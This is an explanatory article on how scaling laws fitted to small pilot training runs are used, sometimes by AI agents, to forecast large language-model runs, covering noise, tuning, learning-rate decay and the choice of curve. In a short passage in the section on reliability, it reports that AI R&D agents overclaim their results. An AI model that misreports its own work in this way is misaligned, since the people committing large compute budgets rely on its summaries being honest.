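# Can AI agents reliably predict large training runs from small experiments?

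## What it means to predict a large training run

AI developers forecast how a large language model will turn out by first training many small ones. They fit a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of the small runs and extrapolate it to a model size nobody has trained yet. AI agents, which are language models that plan, run and interpret experiments through tools with little human direction, now do part of this work. It matters whether they do it well because developers use the forecast to decide how to spend a very large amount of computing, and they may not notice a mistake until they have used much of it.

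### Training, loss and compute

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its parameters. In pre-training, the developer runs text through the model and adjusts every parameter slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Most of what the model can do comes from repeating this procedure over billions or trillions of tokens.

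The classic scaling laws describe only pre-training, but other stages follow it. OpenAI pre-trained GPT-4 to predict the next token and then fine-tuned it with human feedback (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says pre-training took 90–99% of all training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, but that later stages now use significant compute and add capability of their own.

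Loss is the usual measure of how well pre-training went. It is calculated on text outside the training data, by averaging the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. Lower is better. A loss of 2.53 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 8% (as a geometric average), and a loss of 1.97 to about 14%. Even a perfect model would not reach zero, because most sentences can continue in more than one way.

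Three quantities describe the size of a run. N is the number of parameters. D is the number of training tokens the model processes, and *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) includes repeats of the same text in this number. C is the compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). For ordinary models, C is roughly 6ND. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) compared this approximation with a fuller count for six models, and the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher.

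The developer also has to choose hyperparameters, which are training settings such as the learning rate (how far each adjustment moves the parameters) and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments).

### Why developers predict instead of trying

A developer can train a small model ten different ways and keep the best, but Hoffmann and colleagues note that it is typically feasible to train a large model only once. OpenAI likewise says it worked on forecasting because extensive tuning was not feasible at the full size of GPT-4. A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on a single GPU, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*, while Meta used up to 16,000 GPUs to train the largest Llama 3 model, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

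So the developer uses small training runs, called pilot runs, to predict the target run, which is the large run that the budget is meant for.

DeepMind's Gopher is the standard example of splitting compute badly between N and D. It had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded from over 400 smaller runs that the same compute would produce a better model if it were about four times smaller and trained on about four times more text. They then trained that model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on nearly every task they tried. Gopher's developers had chosen their split in line with *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which favoured larger models over more data, and nothing had gone wrong in the training itself.

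Pilot runs are expensive in total, though, so an agent that plans them spends significant money before it predicts anything. Lourie and colleagues report that experiments now account for more of the cost of developing a model than the final training run does.

### The standard scaling law

The formula that most researchers fit comes from Hoffmann and colleagues:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

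L is the loss at the end of training. The other five symbols are numbers that the fit has to find.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret it as the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that even an ideal model could not eliminate.

The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the penalty for limited model size. The coefficient $A$ sets how large the penalty is, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast it shrinks as $N$ grows. With $\alpha$ at about 0.35, each doubling of $N$ removes roughly a fifth of this penalty and does not change the rest of the loss.

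The term $B/D^{\beta}$ is the matching penalty for limited training, since the model takes a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. B and β have the same roles as A and α do for model size.

The split between N and D matters because the loss cannot fall below $E + B/D^{\beta}$, however large N becomes. A developer who only enlarges the model eventually gains little, because the term that depends on N is already close to zero. One pilot run is never enough to fit the formula, because it yields a single loss, and estimating the five unknown numbers takes many runs that vary N and D separately.

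### One scale-up in numbers

A pilot run might train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, while a target run the size of Chinchilla trains one with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The target has 70 times as many parameters and tokens, so it uses 4,900 times as much compute.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) gives the best published values of the five fitted numbers for this family of models. It recovered 240 of the original results from a chart and repeated the fit, which gave E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

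| | Pilot run | Target run |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | 1 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens, D | 20 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute, C ≈ 6ND | 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Floor, E | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Penalty for limited size | 0.3572 | 0.0815 |
| Penalty for limited training | 0.3557 | 0.0752 |
| Loss from the formula | 2.5301 | 1.9739 |

Most of the loss at the target is the floor. The two penalties together fall from 0.71 to 0.16, so further scaling could lower the loss by at most 0.16.

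Before rounding, Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, α = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and β = 0.2849. With these numbers, the sum for the pilot run is again 2.53. The rounded and unrounded versions differ there by less than 0.001, so no experimenter could tell them apart from that run. For the target, the unrounded numbers give 1.92 instead of 1.97.

A gap of 0.05 matters because, by the corrected numbers, lowering the loss from 1.97 to 1.92 would take about ten times the target's compute, with N and D growing in step. A developer who trusted the wrong version would expect a loss that takes far more compute to reach. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting program that had stopped too early, an error that nobody would notice by looking at this pilot run.

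### Four things people ask of pilot runs

"Predicting a large run" covers several different requests, and they are not equally hard.

The most literal prediction is of the target run's loss. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss with a simpler formula, $L(C) = aC^{b} + c$, where loss $L$ depends only on compute $C$. It fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using partial results. The forecast was highly accurate, but OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

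More often, the developer has a fixed budget and wants to know the best split between N and D, or the best hyperparameters. For Llama 3, Meta made pilot runs of between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the best model size at each budget, and extended the trend to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The trend gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters. This kind of prediction tolerates more error than a loss forecast. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that the curve of loss against model size becomes flatter around its lowest point as budgets grow, so a small error in the split has little effect on the loss. The best split also depends on the goal. The common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for the lowest loss at a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, and a developer who expects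 heavy use of the model may prefer a smaller one that is cheaper to run.

Developers can also use pilot runs to predict which of two methods, such as two training datasets or two model designs, will do better at full size. Only the ranking has to be right, so a formula that overestimates both losses by the same amount still works. The ranking will be wrong if the loss curves cross, so that one method is ahead in every pilot run but behind at the target size. *DataDecide* (2025) studied such choices by training models on 25 text datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and measuring how accurately the small models' results predicted which datasets were better at the largest size.

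People outside the laboratory mostly care about what the model will be able to do. This is the hardest of the four things to predict, because loss is an average over all text and a skill is much narrower. A forecast has to either relate compute to loss and then loss to a test score, or predict the score directly from compute. OpenAI had some success with the direct method, using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems from a set of programming exercises. But it also reported a task on which models had been getting worse with scale until GPT-4 reversed the trend, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a further decline.

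### What agents do, and what "reliable" would require

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, divide making a scaling law into four stages: designing the set of runs, training the models, evaluating them, and fitting the formula. As of late 2026, agents can help with all four. Ha (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describes coding agents that write code, launch experiments and analyse the results, but finds that fully autonomous agents explore a narrow range of ideas and favour short-sighted improvements. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that enters Anthropic's codebase, according to *Turning compute into intelligence*, Air Street Press' interview with an Anthropic researcher. In that account, people still decide on the big training runs, and use experiments to reduce their uncertainty before committing the compute.

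*SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the whole job directly. The agent sees a catalogue of past training runs, and the benchmark charges it for each result it requests, usually the amount of compute that the run used. The agent requests results in batches, revises its formula as they arrive, decides when to stop, and submits a final formula. The benchmark then scores that formula on larger runs whose results the agent could not request. Because no training takes place, it is practical to repeat the test hundreds of times.

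To count as reliable, an agent must first make forecasts with small errors. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws and concluded that an error of 4% of the loss is usually about the best one can get. It adds that forecasts with errors of up to 20% can still distinguish between many of the choices developers face. A 20% error is acceptable for coarse choices between methods, but it is much too large for the scale-up above, where even 4% of the target's loss is 0.08, half of what remained above the floor. Percentages of the total loss make forecasts look better than they are, because the floor makes up most of the total and scaling doesn't change it.

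An agent should also state accurately how uncertain its forecast is. If it gives 90% ranges, about nine in ten results should fall inside them. Uncertainty grows with the distance between the pilot runs and the target, as Zhao and Ren show, so a range that looks sensible near the pilot runs can be far too narrow at 4,900 times the compute. Human experts also give ranges that are too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that justifying the ranges in the original Chinchilla work would have taken about 600,000 training runs, when the researchers probably had fewer than 500.

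Reliable prediction requires bad failures to be rare, and a good typical score does not guarantee that. Benchmarks in this area often use R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average of the test results, and negative for worse ones. An agent with a respectable median R² can still score below zero in a large share of its attempts. In the benchmark of Meng and colleagues, nearly a third of attempts scored zero or worse, or gave no usable score, when agents had to buy their own data. Since a developer makes the target run only once, the share of bad attempts matters more than the median.

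Finally, the agent has to report honestly what it did and how well it worked, including the pilot runs that did not fit. The people who commit the compute will mostly read the agent's summary rather than redo its analysis. Overclaiming is already a real concern. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) answers its title question with the subtitle "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise".

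## Running and tuning the small experiments

The loss of a pilot run depends on the random seed, the hyperparameters and the learning-rate schedule as well as on model size. The scaling law fitted to those losses also depends on which parameters the researcher counts. Errors can therefore enter before anyone fits a curve. The worst errors are those that vary with model size, because they change the slope of the curve, which determines a long-range forecast. An error that raised every loss by the same proportion would only shift the curve.

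### Noise between identical runs

Training starts from random parameter values and processes the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different losses. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this variation for a model with 300 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens, using five runs per condition. Fixing either the starting values or the text order removed little of the variation. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0082 when both varied, 0.0076 when only the starting values varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied.

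The 1-billion-parameter pilot run in the earlier example had a loss of 2.53, of which 0.71 was above the floor. Noise of 0.008 would be 0.3% of the total loss, but just over 1% of the 0.71 that scaling can reduce.

Noise can be larger than this. *Data Scaling Laws in NMT* (2022), a study of machine translation, found that the loss varied by up to 2% between runs. Simulating noise of that size gave a standard deviation of 0.02 in the fitted exponent. An error of 0.02 in the exponent changes the predicted penalty by about 15% over a thousandfold increase in scale.

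Benchmark scores are noisier than loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens under eight seeds. Benchmark accuracy varied greatly, even when the text order stayed the same, while perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on Wikipedia text was relatively stable. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) fitted scaling laws under three seeds for models of 30, 136 and 233 million parameters. Fit accuracy hardly changed with the seed on most tasks but was less stable on tasks that need a lot of reasoning.

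Choshen and colleagues call it wasteful to repeat every run to reduce seed noise. They recommend training more model sizes instead, since each new size also brings a new seed. They add that it is hard to tell whether a particular seed was unusually lucky without more information, so an agent has no good basis for deleting a pilot run just because it lies off the curve. Seed noise tends to average out over many runs, but errors from poor tuning and inconsistent counting do not.

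### Why Kaplan and Hoffmann gave opposite advice

The best-known disagreement about scaling laws came from choices that mattered only in small models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that, with compute $C$, the best model size grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best number of training tokens as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both grow as roughly $C^{0.5}$. For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 law calls for a model about 155 times larger and about 6.5 times as many tokens, while the 2022 law multiplies both by about 32. GPT-3 and several later models, including Gopher, followed the 2020 law.

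Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate usually falls towards the end of training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this decay to the length of each run. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation and several others with over 900 training runs, using 16 model sizes from 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced the 2020 result, then corrected one choice at a time. The table gives the exponent $a$ in $N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{a}$ after each step, on two text datasets.

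| Set-up | RefinedWeb | OpenWebText2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 set-up | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| Count the output layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.699 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.603 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.571 | 0.574 |
| Tune batch size, learning rate and β₂ for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.518 |

The output layer converts the model's internal result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It is large even in a small model because its size depends on the vocabulary. Leaving it out of the compute count understated compute by roughly 10% for the larger models and roughly 90% for the smallest.

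Warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used about 1.6 billion tokens of warm-up for every model size. At small budgets, the best run would have ended before warm-up did, so small models had to train on extra tokens to finish it. That left less of the budget for parameters, and the best model looked smaller than it should have been. This effect disappeared as budgets grew, which made the best model size seem to rise very fast with budget.

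The last correction was tuning. With a batch of about half a million tokens, the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. Smaller batches fixed this only after Porian and colleagues also raised β₂, which controls how far back the optimizer averages information about past steps. The usual value of 0.95 worked poorly with small batches, and a search over learning rate and batch size alone would have missed that.

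Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run changed the exponent by only 0.03. So Hoffmann and colleagues were right about the best split of compute between model size and training data, but mostly wrong about what caused the earlier study's error.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mainly through algebra. Kaplan and colleagues had left out the embedding parameters, which form the table that converts each token into numbers the model can process. Pearce and Song found that in the Chinchilla models the total parameter count is close to

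$$N_{\text{total}} = N + 47{,}491\,N^{1/3}$$

where $N$ here excludes embeddings. By this formula, embeddings make up half of a model with 10 million other parameters, under 5% of one with a billion, and about 0.3% of one with 70 billion. Pearce and Song then rewrote the Chinchilla scaling law in terms of $N$ without embeddings and simulated models of the sizes used in 2020. The fitted exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, although the formula that generated the data has an exponent near 0.5 at large sizes. Five real models, with between 0.8 and 4.6 million parameters, gave 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

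The two papers disagree about how much of the gap comes from counting, partly because they start from different figures. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 to adjust for their large batches. Pearce and Song explain the 0.73, while Porian and colleagues start from the 0.88. When Porian and colleagues kept their tuned settings but restored the old count and the old warm-up, they got 0.717. Counting and warm-up are therefore enough to explain the 0.73, and poor tuning accounts for most of the difference between that and 0.88. The corrected advice seems secure, because *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed it.

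Checking only the loss curve can miss serious errors in the recommended model sizes. In the reproduction of the 2020 set-up, poor tuning made the small models' losses too high, and the missing layer made their compute figures too low. These two errors nearly cancelled, so the curve of best loss against compute almost matched the corrected one, even though the recommended model sizes were badly wrong.

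### Skipping the learning-rate decay

Many researchers now use a warmup-stable-decay schedule, in which the learning rate rises, stays constant for most of the run and falls at the end. A single long run can then supply results for several token budgets, because the researcher can branch off a short decay phase from each of several saved copies of the model. The decay phases still take a lot of compute. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens, and the decay phases took 78.6% of the compute. An agent with limited compute therefore has a reason to skip them and fit the losses measured without decay.

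Ajroldi and colleagues found that, at the same hyperparameters, larger models gained consistently more from learning-rate decay, and the gain also tended to grow over the course of training. Some earlier work had argued instead that decay lowers every loss by the same amount. A scaling law fitted to runs without decay would therefore underestimate how much loss improves with scale. The best learning rate was also up to four times as high after decay as before it, so an agent that tuned on runs without decay would carry forward a value that is too low.

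Whether the small runs need learning rate decay depends on what the forecast is for. Porian and colleagues got the right split between N and D with a constant learning rate, using about half the compute of runs with matched decay. But they also found that decay lowers the loss more as compute grows, so forecasting the loss requires runs with decay. Lourie and colleagues, who experimented only with very small models, report that adding decay cut the mean squared error of their loss forecasts by 98%.

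Ajroldi and colleagues also fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size, using models of up to 983 million parameters, and tested them on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. On average, the predictions differed from the best values they found there by 37% for the learning rate and 22% for the batch size. These errors are quite small, given that neighbouring values in their search differed by a factor of two. But an agent may not be able to reuse a formula from another paper. For a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, their formula gives a learning rate of about 0.0004, while the one from Porian and colleagues gives about 0.0018. Ajroldi and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in data, model design and training set-up.

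### How much tuning small models need

*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and refitted several sets of runs in different ways, including the authors' own runs with models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. When the fit used only models of up to about 100 million parameters, the predicted best ratio of tokens to parameters changed a lot. Lourie and colleagues summarise the survey as showing that scaling laws fitted to models of 100 million parameters or fewer are unreliable.

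The survey also compared fits that used the best learning rate for each run with fits that used a single rate throughout, and the resulting laws differed dramatically. The lowest fitting error came from using 0.001 everywhere, which was the best rate for the 1-billion-parameter models but not for the small ones. A low fitting error is therefore poor evidence that the small models were well tuned. Porian and colleagues propose accurate extrapolation as a better sign. In their work, the loss curve extrapolated well to larger budgets only after they had tuned the settings for each model size.

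Lourie and colleagues think inadequate tuning is the main reason small models have a bad reputation. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, used models of 67 and 134 million parameters to make intermediate decisions, and kept models of 268 million parameters for the final test. At each size, they randomly sampled seven hyperparameters, including the learning rate, batch size, warm-up and weight decay. They tried more than 800 combinations at each of the four smallest sizes and 64 at the largest. They fixed the random seeds so the runs differed mainly in their hyperparameters.

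They then asked what law they would have found with fewer attempts. The first two columns of the table give their result. The other two follow from the share of random settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, which was 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. (Bits per character is the loss measured in base-2 logarithms and divided among characters instead of tokens.)

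| Settings tried per size | Scaling law | Chance that no setting is near the best, 4 million | Same chance, 134 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible | 72% | 27% |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate | 27% | 0.5% |
| 64 | Visible, but extrapolates weakly | 0.5% | Under 0.001% |
| 256 | Accurate | Under 0.001% | Under 0.001% |

Four attempts at 134 million parameters are about as likely to succeed as sixteen at 4 million, so a researcher who gives every size the same small number of attempts will leave the smallest models furthest from their best loss. The 0.1-bit standard for success is also loose. The full law's typical error on the 268-million-parameter models was about 0.0045 bits, so an accurate law needs settings that bring each model much closer than 0.1 bits to its best loss.

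Tuning on this scale takes relatively little compute. If tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. Trying 256 settings at each of the four smallest sizes would then take about a third of the compute of one billion-parameter run. The work is tedious for people but easy to automate, so it suits an agent, provided the agent does the full search instead of stopping after a handful of attempts.

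Tuning gets easier as models grow because fewer hyperparameters matter. Near the best settings, the loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl, steep in some directions and almost flat in others. Lourie and colleagues call the number of steep directions the effective number of hyperparameters, $\gamma$, and estimate that it falls to one in their larger models. The expected gap between the best result from $M$ random settings and the best possible result shrinks as $M^{-2/\gamma}$. In their example, a search that needs 100 settings when $\gamma$ is 2 needs about 14 when it is 1 and almost 860 when it is 3. They also tried to find one formula for how the whole surface changes with model size, but none of their attempts worked consistently, so they tune each size separately.

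The survey's warning applies to ordinary amounts of tuning, and Lourie and colleagues agree with it there. Their positive result extrapolates only a fairly short distance. The 268-million-parameter models were 8 times as large as the largest models in the fit, which is about 64 times the compute, compared with 4,900 times in the earlier example. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on separate samples of 128 runs, the laws agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because each sample gave a different floor.

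Lourie and colleagues also judged their laws by predicted loss, while the survey's finding about small models concerned the best split of compute between model size and data. This difference probably explains another apparent contradiction: Lourie and colleagues got a reasonable law from each of six ways of counting parameters, whereas Pearce and Song found that the count changed the answer completely. An inconsistent count can have little effect on a loss forecast over a modest range and still make the recommended model size badly wrong. With enough tuning, then, tiny models can follow a real scaling law, but nobody has shown that they can replace larger pilot runs in a forecast that spans thousands of times the compute.

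### How the forecast amplifies errors

Lourie and colleagues use a simplified case to show what an error in one pilot run does to the forecast. Assume that the floor E is known. With the best split at each budget, the excess loss L − E is a power of compute, so its logarithm plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line. Call the logarithm of the excess loss $y$ and the logarithm of compute $u$. If the researcher fits the line to $K$ scales by ordinary least squares, the forecast at a target $u_\star$ is a weighted sum of the measurements:

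$$\hat{y}(u_\star) = \sum_{j=1}^{K} h_j\, y_j, \qquad h_j = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{(u_\star - \bar{u})(u_j - \bar{u})}{\sum_k (u_k - \bar{u})^2}$$

Here $\bar{u}$ is the average of the $u_j$. The term $1/K$ is there because the fitted line always passes through the average of the points. The other term is a point's effect on the slope, multiplied by the distance from $\bar{u}$ to the target.

Suppose there are four scales, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and the target has a thousand times the compute of the largest. In powers of ten, the scales are at 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the target is at 6. The average of the four scales is 1.5, their squared distances from it add up to 5, and the target is 4.5 above it. The weights are therefore $h_j = 0.25 + 0.9\,(u_j - 1.5)$.

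| Relative compute of the pilot run | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the forecast | −1.10 | −0.20 | 0.70 | 1.60 |
| Example of a tuning error in the excess loss | +20% | +10% | +5% | +2% |

The weights add up to 1, so if the excess loss were 10% too high at every scale, the forecast would also be 10% too high. But the smallest scale has a negative weight, so if its excess loss alone is 1% too high, the line becomes steeper and the forecast falls by 1.1%.

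If the noise is independent and equally large at each scale, the standard deviation of the forecast is the noise in one measurement multiplied by the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which is about 2.1. Seed noise of about 1% in the excess loss would then become roughly 2% at the target, which is tolerable for most purposes. Placing the four scales half as far apart on the logarithmic axis, with the largest unchanged, would raise the factor to 3.4. This fits the view of Lourie and colleagues that a few well-separated scales should be much more informative than many close together.

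Tuning errors are more dangerous than seed noise because nearly all of them make the measured loss too high, since an incomplete search can miss the best settings but can't beat them. The error is usually largest in the smallest models, which are the most sensitive to tuning. Porian and colleagues found that correcting the warm-up and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at small compute budgets but made little difference at large ones. The bottom row of the table shows a milder case, in which the four errors together make the predicted excess loss about 14% too low, even though every measurement was too high.

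This is why badly tuned small models make scaling look too good. Part of the improvement from one size to the next comes from the tuning problem going away, but extrapolating the fitted line assumes that all of it comes from compute and will continue. By the corrected Chinchilla numbers, excess loss falls as $C^{-0.178}$, so if a forecast of excess loss is 14% too low, reaching it would take about 2.4 times the planned compute. The problem would not be visible in the plot, because errors that shrink steadily with size still leave the points close to a straight line.

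When the floor must be estimated in the same fit, the weights are no longer exact, though Lourie and colleagues say the fit can behave similarly.

### Dividing the tuning runs among scales

The same weights suggest where to spend a tuning budget. In an appendix, Lourie and colleagues combine them with the rate at which random search closes in on the best settings. If $M_j$ is the number of settings tried at scale $j$ and $c_j$ is the cost of one run there, the problem is to minimise

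$$\sum_j |h_j|\,A_j\,M_j^{-2/\gamma_j} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j c_j M_j = \text{budget}$$

where $A_j$ describes how widely the losses spread at that scale. The solution spends compute so that one more unit of it would reduce the error equally at every scale:

$$M_j = \left(\frac{2\,|h_j|\,A_j}{\gamma_j\,\lambda\,c_j}\right)^{\gamma_j/(\gamma_j+2)}$$

The number $\lambda$ is the same for all scales, and the researcher adjusts it until the runs use up the budget. A scale gets more runs if its weight is large and each of its runs takes little compute.

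Lourie and colleagues work through an example with four scales, each using four times as much compute per run as the one before, and forecast one step past the largest. From smallest to largest, the scales have weights of −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 in the forecast. The second scale has no influence on the forecast, so it gets a single run to anchor the fit. The largest scale gets about 20% fewer runs than the third but more than three times as much compute.

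The longer forecast in the table gives a more lopsided plan. If we use their assumption that $\gamma$ is 2 at the two smaller scales and 1 at the two larger ones, and assume the spread of losses is the same at all four, the formula gives roughly 207, 28, 8 and 5 runs, from the smallest scale to the largest, for a budget of about 6,300 times the compute of the smallest run. The five largest runs use almost 80% of the compute. Splitting the runs evenly would allow five or six at every scale on the same budget, but the error bound would be about 3.5 times as large, mostly because the smallest models would be so badly tuned.

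The plan depends heavily on its assumptions, including a value of $\gamma$ that the researcher has to guess before running the experiments. If $\gamma$ were 2 instead of 1 at the largest scale, the error after five runs there would be five times as large as planned. The derivation also leaves out seed noise, and Lourie and colleagues say their analysis of random search no longer holds once noise is included. With noise, the lowest loss among 207 runs may partly reflect a lucky seed, so further searching stops being useful at some point. They have not yet carried out the protocol themselves, so the case for it still rests on the algebra.

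## Choosing the type of curve

The researcher must choose a type of formula, called the functional form, to fit to the losses from the pilot runs. The form sets the shape of the curve before fitting, which finds only the numbers, such as the floor and the exponents. Choosing a form therefore means assuming something about sizes nobody has trained yet, for example that the loss has a floor or that the trend never bends.

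### Two curves that match the same pilot runs

The simplest form is a pure power law, $L = ax^{-b}$, which has two numbers to fit. Here $L$ is the loss and $x is whatever the researcher is scaling, such as compute. This form can describe only a loss that falls towards zero by the same percentage with every doubling of $x$, which makes a straight line on logarithmic axes. Adding a floor, $E$, gives $L = E + ax^{-b}$, which has three numbers to fit. Only the part of the loss above the floor now falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling, so the line gradually flattens.

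These two forms can be almost impossible to tell apart over the range of the pilot runs. Let $x$ be compute relative to the smallest pilot run, and compare these curves:

$$L = 1.8 + 1.2\,x^{-0.15} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L = 3.0\,x^{-0.0483}$$

| Relative compute, $x$ | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with a floor | 3.00 | 2.65 | 2.40 | 2.23 | 2.01 |
| Loss from the pure power law | 3.00 | 2.68 | 2.40 | 2.15 | 1.72 |
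| Difference | 0% | 1.3% | 0% | 3.5% | 15% |

If the largest pilot run is at $x = 100$, the curves never differ by more than about 1.3% within the data. At a target of $x = 100{,}000$, the first curve predicts a loss of 2.01 and the second predicts 1.72. The second prediction is below the first curve's floor, so if the loss really has that floor, no amount of compute will reach 1.72. Reaching a loss of 2.01 takes 100,000 units of compute according to the first curve and only about 3,900 according to the second.

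One more run at $x = 1{,}000$ would separate the two curves. They differ there by 0.077, more than nine times the seed noise of 0.008 measured in small models, and the run would take 1% of the target's compute. A run at $x = 10$ would take a hundredth of that compute, and the curves differ there by 0.035, still about four times the noise. But this run is much easier to misread. If the floor is real, a pure power law refitted to the runs at 1, 10 and 100 still passes within 0.9% of every point, with an R² of 0.996 on the logarithms. If the pure power law is right but poor tuning makes the smallest run's loss 2.6% too high, the three points bend exactly as they would with a floor. Errors of that size are common in badly tuned small models.

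A high R² is therefore weak evidence that a curve is the right type. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) warns that in probability distributions, too, a power law can explain most of the variance in data that do not follow one.

*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) reports a real case from the Pythia family of open models. A pure power law fitted to a five-point grid of pilot runs predicted a loss 0.50 too low for the 12-billion-parameter model. Adding a floor to the power law cut the average error on held-out models from 22% to 5.9%. On a second set of Pythia models, trained on text without duplicates, the floor cut the error from 22% to 10%, which is still large.

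### Forms that combine model size and data

A developer who wants to know how to split compute between parameters and tokens needs a formula with both $N$ and $D$ in it. Kaplan and colleagues proposed this one in 2020:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

This curve has four numbers to fit. With unlimited data it becomes a pure power law in $N$, and with unlimited parameters it becomes a pure power law in $D$. It has no floor, so the predicted loss goes to zero if $N$ and $D$ both keep growing. The outer exponent applies to the whole sum, so the benefit of extra parameters depends on the amount of data.

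The sum that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced, $E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D^{\beta}$, has five fitted constants. It adds a floor, $E$, but drops the interaction between model size and amount of training text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, going from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the loss by 0.077 whether the model trains on 20 billion tokens or 2 trillion. A researcher can test whether the interaction is negligible with four runs, by training two model sizes on two amounts of text and checking whether the larger model lowers the loss equally on both.

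*Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) ran a more thorough version of this test on Farseer, a public set of 404 training runs. It estimated the mixed derivative $\partial^2 L/\partial N\,\partial D$, which measures how the benefit of extra parameters changes with the amount of data. Any formula that adds a function of $N$ to a function of $D$ makes this derivative zero. In the data it was non-zero everywhere and mostly negative, so extra parameters usually helped more when there was more text. Hoffmann's sum was accurate in the middle of the grid but several percent off in the corners, where a small model trains on a lot of text or a large one on very little.

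Their remedy is a coupling exponent $k$, which brings the number of fitted values to six:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives Hoffmann's sum. Mlodozeniec and Frei list several other papers from 2025 and 2026 that use the same form. For a fixed amount of compute, the split that minimises the bracket also minimises the bracket raised to a positive power, so the algebra for the best split is unchanged, but the fitted values of $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ change. Videau and colleagues found that the two forms give best ratios of tokens to parameters that diverge as compute grows, and that differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of frontier models. The choice of form can therefore matter far more for the split than for the predicted loss.

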